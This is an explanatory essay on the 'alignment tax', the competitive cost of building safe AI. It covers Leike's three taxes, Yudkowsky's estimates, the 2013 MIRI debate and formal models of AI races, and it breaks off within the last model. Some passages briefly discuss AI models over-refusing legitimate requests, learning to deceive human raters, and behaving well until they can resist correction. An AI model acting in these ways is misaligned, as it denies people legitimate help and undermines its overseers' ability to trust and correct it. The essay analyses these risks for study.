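# The assumption that safe AI would carry a steep competitive cost

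## What it means for safety to cost something

The safety tax, or alignment tax, is what developers give up in money, time or capability by building a safe AI system instead of an otherwise comparable unsafe one. (Alignment means making an AI system try to do what its developers or users intend.) Early writers on the dangers of advanced AI assumed that this tax would be steep, because a safe system would take longer to build or be less capable. In a race, the developers who took the fewest precautions would then have an advantage.

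Much strategy depended on that assumption. If safety takes a lot of money or time, a careful company loses customers and time to a careless one, and its precautions protect fewer people as customers switch to the rival. People who believed this had reason to focus on restraining the race through laws or agreements among developers. If safety takes little money or time, or brings enough benefit to make up for it, much of the competitive pressure disappears. The older view is still in use. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of the race to build AI with fully general abilities, describes the safety tax as a burden of computation and time that slows development, and reports that people often see spending on safety and spending on capability as substitutes.

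What unsettled the assumption was a training method that made language models better behaved and easier to sell at once.

### Base models and what comes after them

A language model starts out as a base model, trained only to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. A base model has absorbed a great deal of knowledge but is awkward to use. If a user asks it a question, it may answer or continue with more questions, because questions often come in lists in its training text.

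Developers therefore train the model further. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which pushes a model towards answers that people rate highly. Jan Leike, then head of the safety team at OpenAI, described the usual steps in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay available by January 2023. The developer collects typical user prompts, along with good answers written by people, and trains the model to imitate those answers. People then compare several of the model's own answers to the same prompt and mark which is better. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning uses its scores to make high-scoring answers more likely. Finally, people evaluate the result. Most of these steps take some repetition and debugging.

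The raters in this process can reward an answer for being useful and for being harmless, often in the same judgment. So the training that stops a model from insulting a user may also teach it to follow instructions, which makes it hard to say how much of the training cost should be attributed to safety.

### The two extremes, and two responses

The reference entry on LessWrong, an internet forum where much of this discussion took place, notes that "tax" is a slightly misleading word, because the cost may be developers' time, computing power or lost performance as well as money. In the entry's best case, there is no tax and an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned version. In its worst case, aligning the system destroys all of its performance, so the only choices are an unsafe AI or none. The entry says the truth is probably somewhere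 between.

A blog post, *pop culture alignment research and taxes*, describes the upper limit as an infinite tax, meaning that no amount of work would make the system safe. It adds that a tax might be near zero because other researchers have made the safety features very easy to include. The tax therefore depends on current knowledge, and research can change it.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, popularized the term *alignment tax*. Wiktionary traces its first recorded use to a talk he gave in August 2019, in which he credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the subject. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, had proposed that an aligned system would take at least 50% or two years longer to build, whichever was less. Christiano described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment", meaning the gap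 between an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and one that is simply competent.

Christiano saw two ways of dealing with this tax. The first is to pay it, which means that a company or government might accept the extra cost and hold a system back until it is aligned. The summary on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, adds that this could involve persuading individual developers or helping groups of them to coordinate. The second is to reduce the tax through technical work. Researchers can improve the kinds of algorithm that are easy to align until they perform as well as the rest, or they can find ways to align the algorithms that everyone already uses. RLHF is an example of the latter, since it starts with an ordinary base model.

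The two responses help each other, because developers need less willpower to accept a smaller tax. Researchers now design safety methods with this in mind. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that developers are more likely to adopt a technique if it is simple to implement and does little damage to general capability. It presents its own method partly on those grounds, since the method adds synthetic text to the normal training data and needs no new algorithm.

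### Leike's three taxes

A single figure for the cost of safety would hide a lot, and Leike's essay splits it into three.

A **performance tax** is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned baseline. If the unaligned model performs at level Z on some capability and the aligned model only at a lower level Z′, there is a performance tax on that capability. A model can pay it in translation and escape it in programming. Researchers usually measure the loss with standard tests. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) writes it as a subtraction:

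tax = Φ(model before safety training) − Φ(model after safety training)

where Φ is the model's score on a set of general tests.

However, it is hard to say how much a difference in test scores, such as three points on a reading test, is worth to a customer. Leike proposed measuring the tax by how much extra computation the aligned model needs, at the time of use, to raise its score from Z′ back to Z. If it needs T% more, the tax is T%. One way to use the extra computation is to have the model produce several answers and keep the best.

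If the aligned model matches the unaligned one only by always taking the best of two answers, it does twice the work, so the tax is 100%. For a model that needs the best of four answers on only a tenth of its tasks, Leike multiplies four by 10% and gets 40%. By his own definition the tax should be 30%, because the unaligned model also produces one answer to each of those tasks, so only three of the four are extra. Forty per cent would be right only if the system threw away a first answer and then generated four new ones. In general, if a share f of tasks needs the best of n answers, the tax is f × (n − 1).

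The conversion works only if more computation can recover the performance lost to alignment. If a model has learned to refuse a certain kind of request, it may still refuse a customer with a legitimate reason after a hundred attempts, and the tax on that task is then effectively infinite.

A **development tax** is the effort and expense of alignment work, including researchers' time, computing power, and payment for human feedback. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, Leike roughly guessed that this tax was 5 to 20% of the cost of developing GPT-3, its base model. He thought most of it did not depend on the model's size. A roughly fixed cost becomes a smaller share of the total as models become more expensive, but Leike expected companies to spend more on aligning their larger models anyway.

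A **time-to-deployment tax** is the time it takes to align a pretrained model well enough to release it. For GPT-3 this took about nine months. By the time of the essay, OpenAI could produce a pretty good model within three months because it could reuse data and code. Leike warned against projecting that improvement forward, because the existing methods will not be enough once models do work that people struggle to evaluate, and their replacements were still being developed.

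A safe approach can incur one of these costs without the others. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness*, from a group that studies the future of AI, uses a similar division into date, cost and performance, and applies it to schemes that would train the most advanced AIs to have human values. It judges that such schemes would do very well on performance and fairly well on cost, but would probably arrive late. The delay might not matter much in a slow economic contest, but it could be decisive in a fast race.

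*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) separates the data or computation needed to reach a safety target from the capability lost on the way there, and calls only the lost capability the "alignment tax." It also requires that loss to be measured at a fixed level of safety. This is useful because otherwise a method could appear to have a low tax only because it does little to improve safety.

### Where the tax bites

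Leike explains why these costs matter mostly in terms of markets. If several companies have base models of about equal ability, and one aligns its model at some cost to capability X, customers who care about X will move to a competitor. He thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive, especially for customers who build a model into their own software, because they can switch suppliers cheaply. His example was his own company's image generator, DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less use. He added that the products differed in other ways, so the case is suggestive at best.

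A monopolist would face pressure too, because it would lose something from a weaker product and would lose revenue for every day that paying customers had to wait.

The same tax can be tolerable where nobody is selling anything, as in Leike's example of using AI systems to do alignment research. Suppose the research needed for a new model would take computing power worth 1% of that model's development cost. With a performance tax of 1,000%, the work would take eleven times as much computation, or 11% of the development cost. That is a lot of money but perhaps acceptable, provided the tax doesn't grow much from one generation of models to the next. Delay is harder to tolerate even here, because if alignment research falls behind capability, the only option left is to slow AI down, which Leike considered a very difficult coordination problem.

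### When the tax is negative

Alignment can also improve a model. Leike noted that further training sometimes raised scores on standard tests, making the performance tax negative, and that usability improved more than the tests showed. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to base models of similar size. *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) makes the same point about GPT-4, a later OpenAI model that was both better aligned and far more useful than its base model. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), which proposes training AI systems to respect the law, calls this possibility an "alignment subsidy" but leaves open whether its own proposal would produce one.

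The tax may be negative at first, when safety work makes a product more useful, and become positive later. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* compares AI with the car. The first cars were so dangerous that making them safer was a large part of making them useful. Once engineers had made most of the changes that improved both safety and usefulness, further safety measures began to make the ride worse.

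The answer also depends heavily on what an aligned model is compared with. An assistant trained with RLHF is plainly a better product than a base model. But a careless competitor would train its model just as thoroughly to be helpful and leave out the safeguards. An aligned model could lose to that product even if it easily beat its own base model. Leike partly acknowledged this problem when he said that customers' preference for InstructGPT did not reflect the effect of content restrictions, which might carry a tax of their own.

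### Three kinds of safety, three prices

The remaining question is what "safe" covers. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society. It puts both unreliability and possible loss of control under malfunctions. Counting costs requires separating those two, which gives three kinds of safety to consider.

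Everyday good behaviour means following instructions, being civil and not making things up. Customers benefit from it directly and notice within minutes when it is missing, so companies have a commercial reason to provide it.

Preventing catastrophic misuse means stopping people from using a model to cause very large harm, for instance with a biological weapon or a major cyberattack. The safeguard works against one of the company's own users, and most of the people it protects are strangers who will never know about it. Its costs include over-refusal, which is declining harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones, and the resources needed to check what users ask for.

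Preventing loss of control means making sure that an AI system doesn't act against its developers' intentions in ways they can no longer correct. Yudkowsky and Christiano mainly had this kind of safety in mind, and evidence from current products is least relevant to it. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* presents the sceptic's argument that RLHF provides no safety worth mentioning, would fail on much more capable models anyway, and so has no place in a discussion of the alignment tax. The post accepts this argument as fair but maintains that the results still call for some explanation.

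The standard of proof also differs. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) observes that ordinary AI work tries to improve the average case, while safety work has to limit how bad the worst case can be, including cases that an adversary searches for. A score of 99.9% on a test is excellent for a writing assistant. But a model that properly handles 99.9% of a million requests for help with a weapon still gives that help a thousand times. With loss of control, a developer may not be able to tell from a model's ordinary behavior whether they have done enough safety work, since a model that would one day resist correction could behave well until then.

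## Early arguments that Friendly AI would be slower and harder to build

In early writing about the dangers of AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted in 2001 that making an AI safe would take little extra work. By 2017 he was arguing that building a safe AI would take at least about 50% longer. Some of his reasons no longer fit the way companies build AI, but others still do.

### A low first estimate

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) set out a design for Friendly AI, his name for advanced AI whose goals are good for humanity. He wrote it for the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and expected to lead its attempt to build such a system.

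He thought Friendly AI might require deep understanding but not much programming. He expected even a project in a great hurry to spend no more than 10% as many programmer-hours on Friendliness as on the rest of the AI. A careless project would therefore have no huge advantage, and any time it saved would probably be small compared with the differences in speed that come from funding and the researchers' ability. On a five-year project, 10% is six months, which could decide a race between two equal teams but would not erase a two-year lead.

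Some of the precautions he described required almost no extra resources. One was an "improvements counter" for a program that rewrites itself. If the program normally makes 1,000 improvements a day, the counter would halt self-improvement after 50,000 improvements made without a programmer's approval, and would shut the program down at 51,000. Counting takes very little computing power. Programmers would also want the feature for ordinary reasons, since without it a program could change beyond recognition overnight.

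Yudkowsky expected companies to put less work into safety than a non-profit would, because they might have limited time for it and might not want a very cautious AI, such as a data-mining system that argues with the chief executive against layoffs in case they are unfriendly. For companies that seriously expected to reach superhuman AI, he recommended building each structural safeguard one step before it became necessary, and teaching the AI the 10% of Friendly content that would do 90% of the job. But if such a company's AI suddenly began to improve itself very quickly, the company would still have a lot of safety work to do and perhaps no time to do it.

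His low estimate applied only if people built AI by understanding how intelligence works. With enough computing power, they could instead use directed evolution, in which a computer generates many variants of a program, keeps the best and repeats the process. Yudkowsky thought an evolved AI would be somewhat harder to make Friendly, and that Friendliness would take up most of the programmers' effort because the computer would do most of the other work. A project that skipped it would therefore finish first. He thought humanity might survive a race among ten leading projects under those conditions, but not among a hundred, because all of them would have to take the precautions. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman later formally modeled this kind of race.

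The exception fits modern AI better than the main estimate does. Companies use enormous amounts of computing power to produce language models that nobody understands in detail, although they don't evolve them in this way. So although Yudkowsky's first figure was low, he wasn't predicting that methods like RLHF would take little extra effort.

### Three reasons to expect a higher cost

Writers on the subject often conflate three claims: that only a small share of possible AIs would be safe, that safety adds work, and that safety rules out the fastest ways of building AI. Each claim has different consequences for a race to build AI.

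In a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) argued that Friendly AI is a small target among all possible minds. He asked readers to imagine a map of these minds, on which humans fill one tiny circle. Two AI designs might have less in common than a person has with a petunia, so developers can't assume that an AI will share human motives just because it is intelligent.

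But a small target can be easy to hit. A ten-digit phone number is one possibility in ten billion, and anyone who knows it can dial it in seconds. The difficulty comes from not knowing how to aim, which is the subject of much of the chapter. Yudkowsky feared that researchers would keep adding algorithms that worked until they had an intelligent program they didn't understand as a whole, and would then believe without good reason that it was friendly.

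If safety only adds work, a careful project has to do everything its rival does plus the safety work. It can make up for the extra work with money, staff or research done in advance.

Yudkowsky's claim about forbidden methods, later in the same chapter, is much more pessimistic. He argued that the most powerful techniques of the time were a poor basis for Friendly AI. He wanted an AI that could repeatedly rewrite itself while keeping exactly the same goal. Users of neural networks couldn't tell how the networks reached a decision. Evolved programs usually did what their makers wanted under tested conditions, but might also do something else. He worried that the field would end up with mature methods that were useless for Friendly AI "without redoing the last three decades of AI work from scratch". A careful project in that position couldn't use most of its rivals' progress, and its delay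 would be far more than 50%.

Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, held a similar view. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) is the transcript of an October 2013 discussion among Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and three critics of MIRI's plans. Muehlhauser thought the easiest and fastest route to AI with general abilities was probably a "massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". He expected people who thought about safety from the beginning to build something very different, just as the designers of autopilot software choose an architecture that lets them guarantee limits on its behavior. He was right that machine learning would be the fast route, but that did not show it was incompatible with safety.

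Yudkowsky's remarks in that discussion help explain why his estimate had risen. He expected 10% of the work to go into getting the AI's basic rule for choosing its goals right, and the other 90% into building the rest of the AI so that this rule kept working as the AI improved itself. In 2001 he had treated Friendliness largely as a separate part of the program that needed a modest amount of work, but he now saw it as a constraint on nearly everything the programmers did.

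### The 50% proposition

Yudkowsky made the most precise version of the argument in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, published in February 2017 on Arbital, an online reference site. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. He was writing for people who agreed that a highly intelligent AI could have almost any goal but doubted that aligning one would add much development time.

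He compared two projects with access to the same ideas about AI capabilities and similar computing power. The responsible project hurries where it can, but is careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25%, and it produces an aligned advanced AI. The other cuts every possible corner and produces an unaligned superintelligence with no limits on what it can do. He proposed that, in the ordinary case, the responsible project will take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. This is serial time, the time taken by steps that have to follow one another.

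If the careless project takes T years, the minimum delay is therefore

delay = min(0.5 × T, 2 years)

The proposition requires a delay of six months for a one-year project and two years for a four-year project. The required delay never exceeds two years, so a ten-year project would need to take only 20% longer to satisfy the proposition. This makes the claim easier to defend for long projects, but the delay may be just as harmful, because two years is enough to lose a race between projects that are only months apart, however long they have been running.

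A project with a 26% chance of success would meet the 25% condition, although it would fail almost three times out of four. The 50% figure is thus the minimum that Yudkowsky expected even a poor chance of survival to require, and a developer who wanted 99% confidence might need much more. In 2013, however, he had argued that a team able to guarantee a 90% chance of success could raise that chance to 99.99999% with slightly more effort. If so, most of the effort would go into understanding the system well enough to have any justified confidence at all.

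The proposition holds knowledge of AI capabilities equal but doesn't specify how much people already know about alignment. If other researchers had worked out good methods beforehand, the responsible project would only have to apply them. Enough early research could therefore make the proposition false.

### Rockets and encryption

Yudkowsky first defended the figure by comparing AI with other kinds of engineering. He argued that it was normal for development to take at least 50% longer when a system had to meet a strong demand for safety, work the first time in conditions that nobody could test in advance, or avoid even one catastrophic failure. In a comment on the page, he added that a system with two or more of these demands would need extraordinary luck to avoid the extra time.

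He gave several examples:

- Engineers can't repair a space probe after launch, so they check and test it far more than usual beforehand.
- NASA wrote almost error-free software for some projects at 100 times the usual cost per line, using repeated reviews and several layers of approval.
- The developers of OpenBSD, a secure operating system, had to keep their code more minimal than that of larger Linux projects. Yudkowsky guessed that they spent much more than 50% extra time on each function.
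- Surgeons probably need at least 50% longer to operate on people than they would need for equally complex operations on large plants, if they could let a tenth of the plants die.

Most of this is informed guesswork. The NASA example has a definite number, but it measures cost per line. Some of the money may have paid for people working in parallel, so a hundredfold cost doesn't mean that a project takes 100 times as long.

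The examples also differ in what they imply for competition. Yudkowsky noted that most of the cost of a rocket goes into keeping it from exploding. But a rocket that explodes doesn't deliver its satellite, so a rival can't win customers by skipping that work. Safety can be very expensive without giving careless companies an advantage, as long as failures hurt customers and customers can see who caused them.

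Flaws are harder to see in encryption, another of his examples. An amateur can write a system they believe is secure with a small part of the effort experts put into making sure theirs is. Customers may not be able to tell the two apart until someone breaks the amateur's version, and until then the amateur can charge less. Users of an AI assistant that ignores instructions will notice and leave, as with the exploding rocket. But they may not notice that an AI would one day escape its developers' control, just as customers may not notice weak encryption.

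### The costs he expected

Yudkowsky also listed precautions that a careful project might have to take, many of which would make it slower than a careless one. It might let the AI improve only those parts of itself that were fairly safe and that nobody vitally needed to understand, so programmers would have to make the other improvements themselves. They also couldn't use a huge neural network wherever it was convenient, because at some points they would need to see what the system was doing.

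Yudkowsky expected that the team would also need to build tools for watching the AI's internal processes, and perhaps a partly separate AI, trained on different data, to inspect the first one. The team might have to avoid renting Amazon's computers because it wouldn't trust Amazon with the code or want the AI so close to the internet.

Human approval would add further delay. In some designs, a person would have to review every major event, so the system could go no faster than its reviewers. Before putting a plan into action, programmers would talk at length with the AI about what it expected to happen, while colleagues slowed the AI down to examine its thoughts. The project would also be quicker to stop everything when something strange happened, whereas a careless team would try one patch after another until the program seemed to run.

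He didn't think the conclusion depended on this exact list. He argued that people who don't fully understand a system can't tell which part will fail, so they have to strengthen all of it. His example was the O-rings, the seals in the Space Shuttle's booster rockets. Builders who don't know beforehand that the O-rings will fail can't reinforce only those. He expected anyone with a serious plan for aligning AI to have their own list of demanding precautions, at least one of which would turn out to be much more work than they had thought.

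His last argument was that people are too optimistic about software. He asked whether a project manager would believe that a critical, highly reliable feature affecting every part of a program would add just 10% to the schedule. In 2001, he himself had allowed at most about 10% for Friendliness.

### What machine-learning researchers objected to

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, and Dario Amodei, now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, were two of the critics in the discussion that Open Philanthropy published. Both doubted that an AI had to be designed around safety from the start.

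Steinhardt described a trade-off between technical work and persuasion. The more technical safety research people do, the later in a project they can add its results. Building safety in from the start takes the least technical work, but someone has to persuade developers to do it. Paul Christiano used similar reasoning when he later proposed aligning the algorithms that everyone already uses. He accepted that safety takes work, but not that it has to rule out the fastest methods.

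Yudkowsky said at the start of the discussion that he knew of no technique that could turn a powerful system "built of arbitrary stuff" into a Friendly AI. When Amodei questioned him, though, he conceded that he was basically happy to use a machine-learning system for vision inside a Friendly AI, because it would only supply information about the world. He worried about a poorly understood component that chose the AI's actions, especially if those actions included changing the AI itself.

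Amodei, Steinhardt and Yudkowsky had been arguing about an imaginary AI that seems to make people happy by making them smile, but fills the world with smiley faces once it becomes powerful enough. Steinhardt and Amodei thought that an AI with such a crude model of the world would break down long before it became dangerous. Amodei suggested that there might be some correlation between an AI being safe and it actually working. Yudkowsky answered that a safe AI does have to work, but that an AI can work without being safe. He said the imaginary AI would understand the difference between happiness and a smiley face perfectly well, and its programmers would be the ones who had misunderstood, because they had never known what goal they had given it.

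His reason was that an AI's observations can correct its beliefs but not its values. An AI that thinks objects fall upwards will make bad predictions, and it will either learn better or be useless. An AI with a slightly wrong goal can pursue it very successfully, and nothing it observes will show that the goal is wrong.

This is the strongest part of his case, but it leaves out paying customers, whose complaints give developers a reason to correct any wrong goal those customers notice. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, later raised a related doubt about whether capability and safety can be separated as easily as the classic arguments suggest, since developers usually work on what a system can do and what it tries to do at the same time. Neither point offers much reassurance about failures that go unnoticed or come too late to correct.

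Steinhardt expected commercial pressure to produce some progress. He argued that as people wanted AI to pursue goals too complicated to write down, they would look for other ways to specify them. His example was a program that watches someone drive and infers what the driver cares about, such as avoiding slippery roads. Yudkowsky asked who was working on the general problem. Steinhardt didn't know of anyone, and Yudkowsky predicted this would still be true in 30 years. Within ten years OpenAI was selling InstructGPT, which it had trained with a model of human preferences. That method, RLHF, doesn't solve the whole problem Yudkowsky had in mind, but Steinhardt was right about the incentive.

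Yudkowsky also said he would change his mind if he saw a gradual commercial path towards AI that could work out what humanity would want on reflection, because he would then expect companies to develop much of the necessary understanding. He didn't see one, because he expected commercial AI to stay well below human levels of abstraction until a sudden jump. His example of a missing ability was an AI that had never heard of video games watching someone play *Super Mario Bros.* and concluding that the player wanted to survive. Language models now routinely infer people's aims, although, unlike the AI in his example, they have read about video games. His expectation about commercial AI was wrong, and it had supported his belief that companies wouldn't do this work.

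### What still applies to trained models

In 2017 Yudkowsky argued that general intelligence doesn't automatically bring alignment or the ability to recognize concepts involving human values. The claim about recognizing concepts now looks largely wrong. Steinhardt had suggested in 2013 that an AI would learn such concepts in order to predict what people do, but that nothing would connect them to its own actions. This fairly describes a base model, which has learned a great deal about kindness and honesty from human writing but has no settled tendency to be kind or honest. RLHF partly connects these concepts to the model's behavior without anyone having to define kindness in code. Much of the extra programming that Yudkowsky expected has therefore proved unnecessary.

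Yudkowsky's answer to Steinhardt is still a serious objection. An AI that learns to predict what people approve of will also learn how to fool them, because deception that raters fail to notice wins their approval too. More human feedback may therefore make a model more pleasant without making it any safer in the cases that worried him.

Yudkowsky ruled out neural networks mainly because he expected an AI to rewrite its own code. He thought each change could permanently distort the AI's goals, so programmers would need something close to proof that the goals would survive. Companies have instead built language models by training one after another, with people deciding what to change and testing the result, which doesn't require a proof. However, some of the competitive disadvantage returns when companies use AI to do AI research, because a careful company that limits this work or checks it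 thoroughly will move more slowly than a careless rival.

The comparison with a space probe depended on a sudden jump in ability. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, an earlier summary of his positions, Yudkowsky predicted that an AI would reach a point where each improvement led to more, quickly taking it close to the limits of its hardware. Nick Bostrom, whose draft of *Superintelligence* Muehlhauser was getting researchers to read, also thought humanity would probably have only one chance. Yudkowsky told Steinhardt and Amodei that he would be much more optimistic if he expected a series of AI disasters of gradually increasing size, because civilization could learn from them.

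Developers can release ordinary products, watch for faults, learn from them and correct them, so the space probe is a poor comparison for those products. It is a better comparison for the first AI that could successfully resist correction, because tests on weaker systems may not show how that AI would behave. The more abrupt the step from those weaker systems to that AI, the more of Yudkowsky's argument holds.

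Several items on his list apply no matter how developers build the AI. A trained model needs monitoring and secure computers as much as a hand-written one does, and its developers still lose time whenever they stop to investigate something strange. Waiting for human approval may put a careful company further behind, in relative terms, as AI improves. If an AI finishes a task in ten minutes and then waits an hour for someone to check it, the careful company needs 70 minutes for work that a careless one completes in ten. Making the AI twice as fast would save the careful company only five of those 70 minutes.

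## The first formal models of a race in which safety costs speed

A careful company that falls behind a careless one can accept being behind or start cutting its own precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice as a simple mathematical game and shows how the danger of a race depends on the speed lost to safety.

### The rules of the game

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which stands for its talent, money and other resources. Capabilities are random numbers between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

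After that, only the winner's precautions matter. The AI works with probability s, in which case the winner gets a payoff of 1 and each losing team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the winner. Otherwise the AI causes a disaster and every team gets 0. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose one team has a capability of 3 and chooses complete safety, and another has a capability of 2.5 and takes no precautions. The careful team scores 2 and loses to the other team, which scores 2.5 and is then certain to cause a disaster.

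Complete safety always lowers a team's score by one point. That point matters less when μ is larger, because the teams are then further apart. If μ is 1, the point equals the whole difference between the best and worst possible teams. If μ is 10, it is a tenth of that difference, and a team gains little by skimping on safety. The fraction 1/μ therefore serves as the safety tax. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) similarly interpret μ as the difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe.

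### How much safety the teams choose

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman looked for the Nash equilibrium in three situations, which differ in what the teams know about capabilities. In a Nash equilibrium, no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

In the no-information case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own, so all n teams choose the same safety level s and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε.

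- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ.
- Winning is worth s to it and a rival's win is worth (1 − e)s, so taking the win from a rival gains it es. The expected gain is therefore ε × es/μ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases its AI is now less likely to work. The expected loss is ε/n.

At the equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so es/μ = 1/n, which gives

s = μ/(en), or 1 if that is smaller.

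With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, both choose s = 0.5. Each still wins half the time, as it would if both were completely safe, but there is now a 50% chance of disaster.

**Private information.** Each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. Stronger teams can afford more caution, and the equilibrium is

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1), or 1 if that is smaller.

**Public information.** Every team knows every capability. The strongest team wins, but its lead over the second team, Δ, limits how careful it can be. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team has to drop below s − Δ. That is worth doing if s − Δ is more than (1 − e)s, the payoff from letting the leader win. The leader therefore chooses the highest safety at which its rival has no reason to overtake:

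s = Δ/e, or 1 if that is smaller.

For example, if the leader has a capability of 3, the rival has 2.7 and e = 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70% chance of disaster. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the rival could win with a safety level just under 0.2 and would prefer that small chance of success to none.

Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the overall risk of disaster:

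- No information: 1 − μ/(en) if μ is below en, and zero otherwise.
- Private information: 1 − nμ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] if μ is below en − e + 1, and (en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)μⁿ] otherwise.
- Public information: 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)] if μ is below e. Otherwise the risk is that same expression plus (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)μⁿ].

### What cheaper safety achieves

For two teams with e = 1, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

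| μ | Cost of complete safety, as a share of the range of capability | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 50% | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 25% | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 10 | 10% | 0% | 1% | 10% |

When safety greatly slows teams down, the race is deadly regardless of what the teams know. As μ approaches zero, the only equilibrium is for every team to take no precautions. This supports the early writers' fear that a large loss of speed from safety would reward whoever took the fewest precautions.

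A lower tax always reduces the risk in this game, but by how much depends on what the teams know. Teams without information become completely safe once μ reaches 2. With public information, the risk for two fully hostile teams is 1/μ − 1/(3μ²) once μ is at least 1. This is roughly as large as the tax, so for the risk to fall to 1%, complete safety would have to set a team back by only about 1% of the range of capability.

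The risk persists because some races are close. At μ = 4, the two teams' capabilities are within one point of each other in 44% of races. The leader is completely safe in the other 56%, but in the close races the average risk is 52%. If the capabilities are exactly equal, the leader takes no precautions, even if they would slow it only slightly.

Armstrong and colleagues thought people could do little to change μ, because the technology largely determines it. Their best suggestion was to direct research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage. This is close to Christiano's later idea of reducing the alignment tax through technical work.

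They saw more room to reduce enmity, for instance by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. With two uninformed teams and μ = 1, lowering e from 1 to 0.5 removes the 50% risk entirely. The windfall clause that Bova and colleagues studied works the same way. Companies promise in advance to give away much of any enormous profit from AI, so they have less to lose if a rival wins the race.

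Mergers also help by reducing the number of teams. At μ = 2 and e = 1, going from two uninformed teams to five raises the risk from 0% to 60%. With public information, it rises from 42% to 67%. This fits Yudkowsky's early guess that a race is harder to survive when more projects take part. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and safety slows them only a little. At μ = 10, five such teams are slightly safer than two, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

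### Why information can hurt

The most surprising result was that teams are safest when they don't know any team's capability, including their own. At μ = 1 and e = 1, two uninformed teams each choose a safety level of 0.5. A team that knows its own capability is 0.6 chooses only 0.3, because it is more worried about losing. A team that knows its own capability would choose 0.5 only if that capability were the highest possible.

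As μ rises and safety slows teams less, public information becomes more dangerous than private information. When teams know only their own capability, a reckless winner is likely only if all n teams are weak, and the chance of that falls as 1/μⁿ. When everyone's capability is public, the leader takes risks whenever the second team is close behind, and the chance of that falls only as 1/μ.

Private information can instead carry the higher risk when enmity is low and safety slows teams considerably. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 0.5, the risk is 56% with private information and 42% with public information. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledged that secrecy can make it harder for teams to trust each other. Hiding progress might therefore increase the enmity that makes the race dangerous.

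Some of the harm from public information comes from the strong assumption that the team with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) generalized the game by adding luck. In this version, a higher score improves a team's chances without guaranteeing victory, and a number m determines how decisive a lead is. As m grows without limit, the results approach those of the original game.

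They found that public information is more dangerous than private information only when small leads are decisive. In their main numerical example, with μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, the switch comes at about m = 6, where a lead of 0.1 gives a team a 65% chance of winning. Below that value of m, public information is safer, because a team that knows it is far ahead can be careful, and in a close race cutting corners no longer guarantees victory. Having no information is still at least as safe as having private information.

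In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought real AI researchers were close to the case of no information, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was or which approach would work. That description no longer fits well. Companies can now test each other's released models directly, which puts them closer to the case of public information, although they know less about the models their rivals keep private.

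### A race run in rounds

In that game, each team chooses its precautions once. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race with many rounds, in which teams can see what their rivals do and copy whatever works best.

In each round, a team plays safe or unsafe. Safe work costs c and moves the team forward one step. Unsafe work costs nothing and is v times as fast. Teams share a market worth b in every round, with faster teams getting more of it, and whoever finishes all W steps first wins a large prize B. A team that always plays unsafe has a probability p of a setback that destroys everything it has earned. If it plays unsafe half the time, the probability is p/2.

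Han and colleagues used evolutionary game theory, which models how strategies spread through a population when players tend to imitate those who do better. Some players were always safe, some were always unsafe, and some began safe and then copied their opponent's previous move.

When the race is short and the prize is far more valuable than the market along the way, two conditions matter. The first compares a world of safe teams with a world of unsafe ones. Two unsafe teams win the prize v times as quickly, but keep it only with probability 1 − p. They are therefore better off being safe if

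p > 1 − 1/v.

The second condition determines whether safe conduct spreads. A safe team gets half the prize against another safe team and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe team gets the whole prize against a safe team and half against another unsafe one, which is three times as much in total, and gets it v times as fast. Safe conduct therefore wins out only if

p > 1 − 1/(3v).

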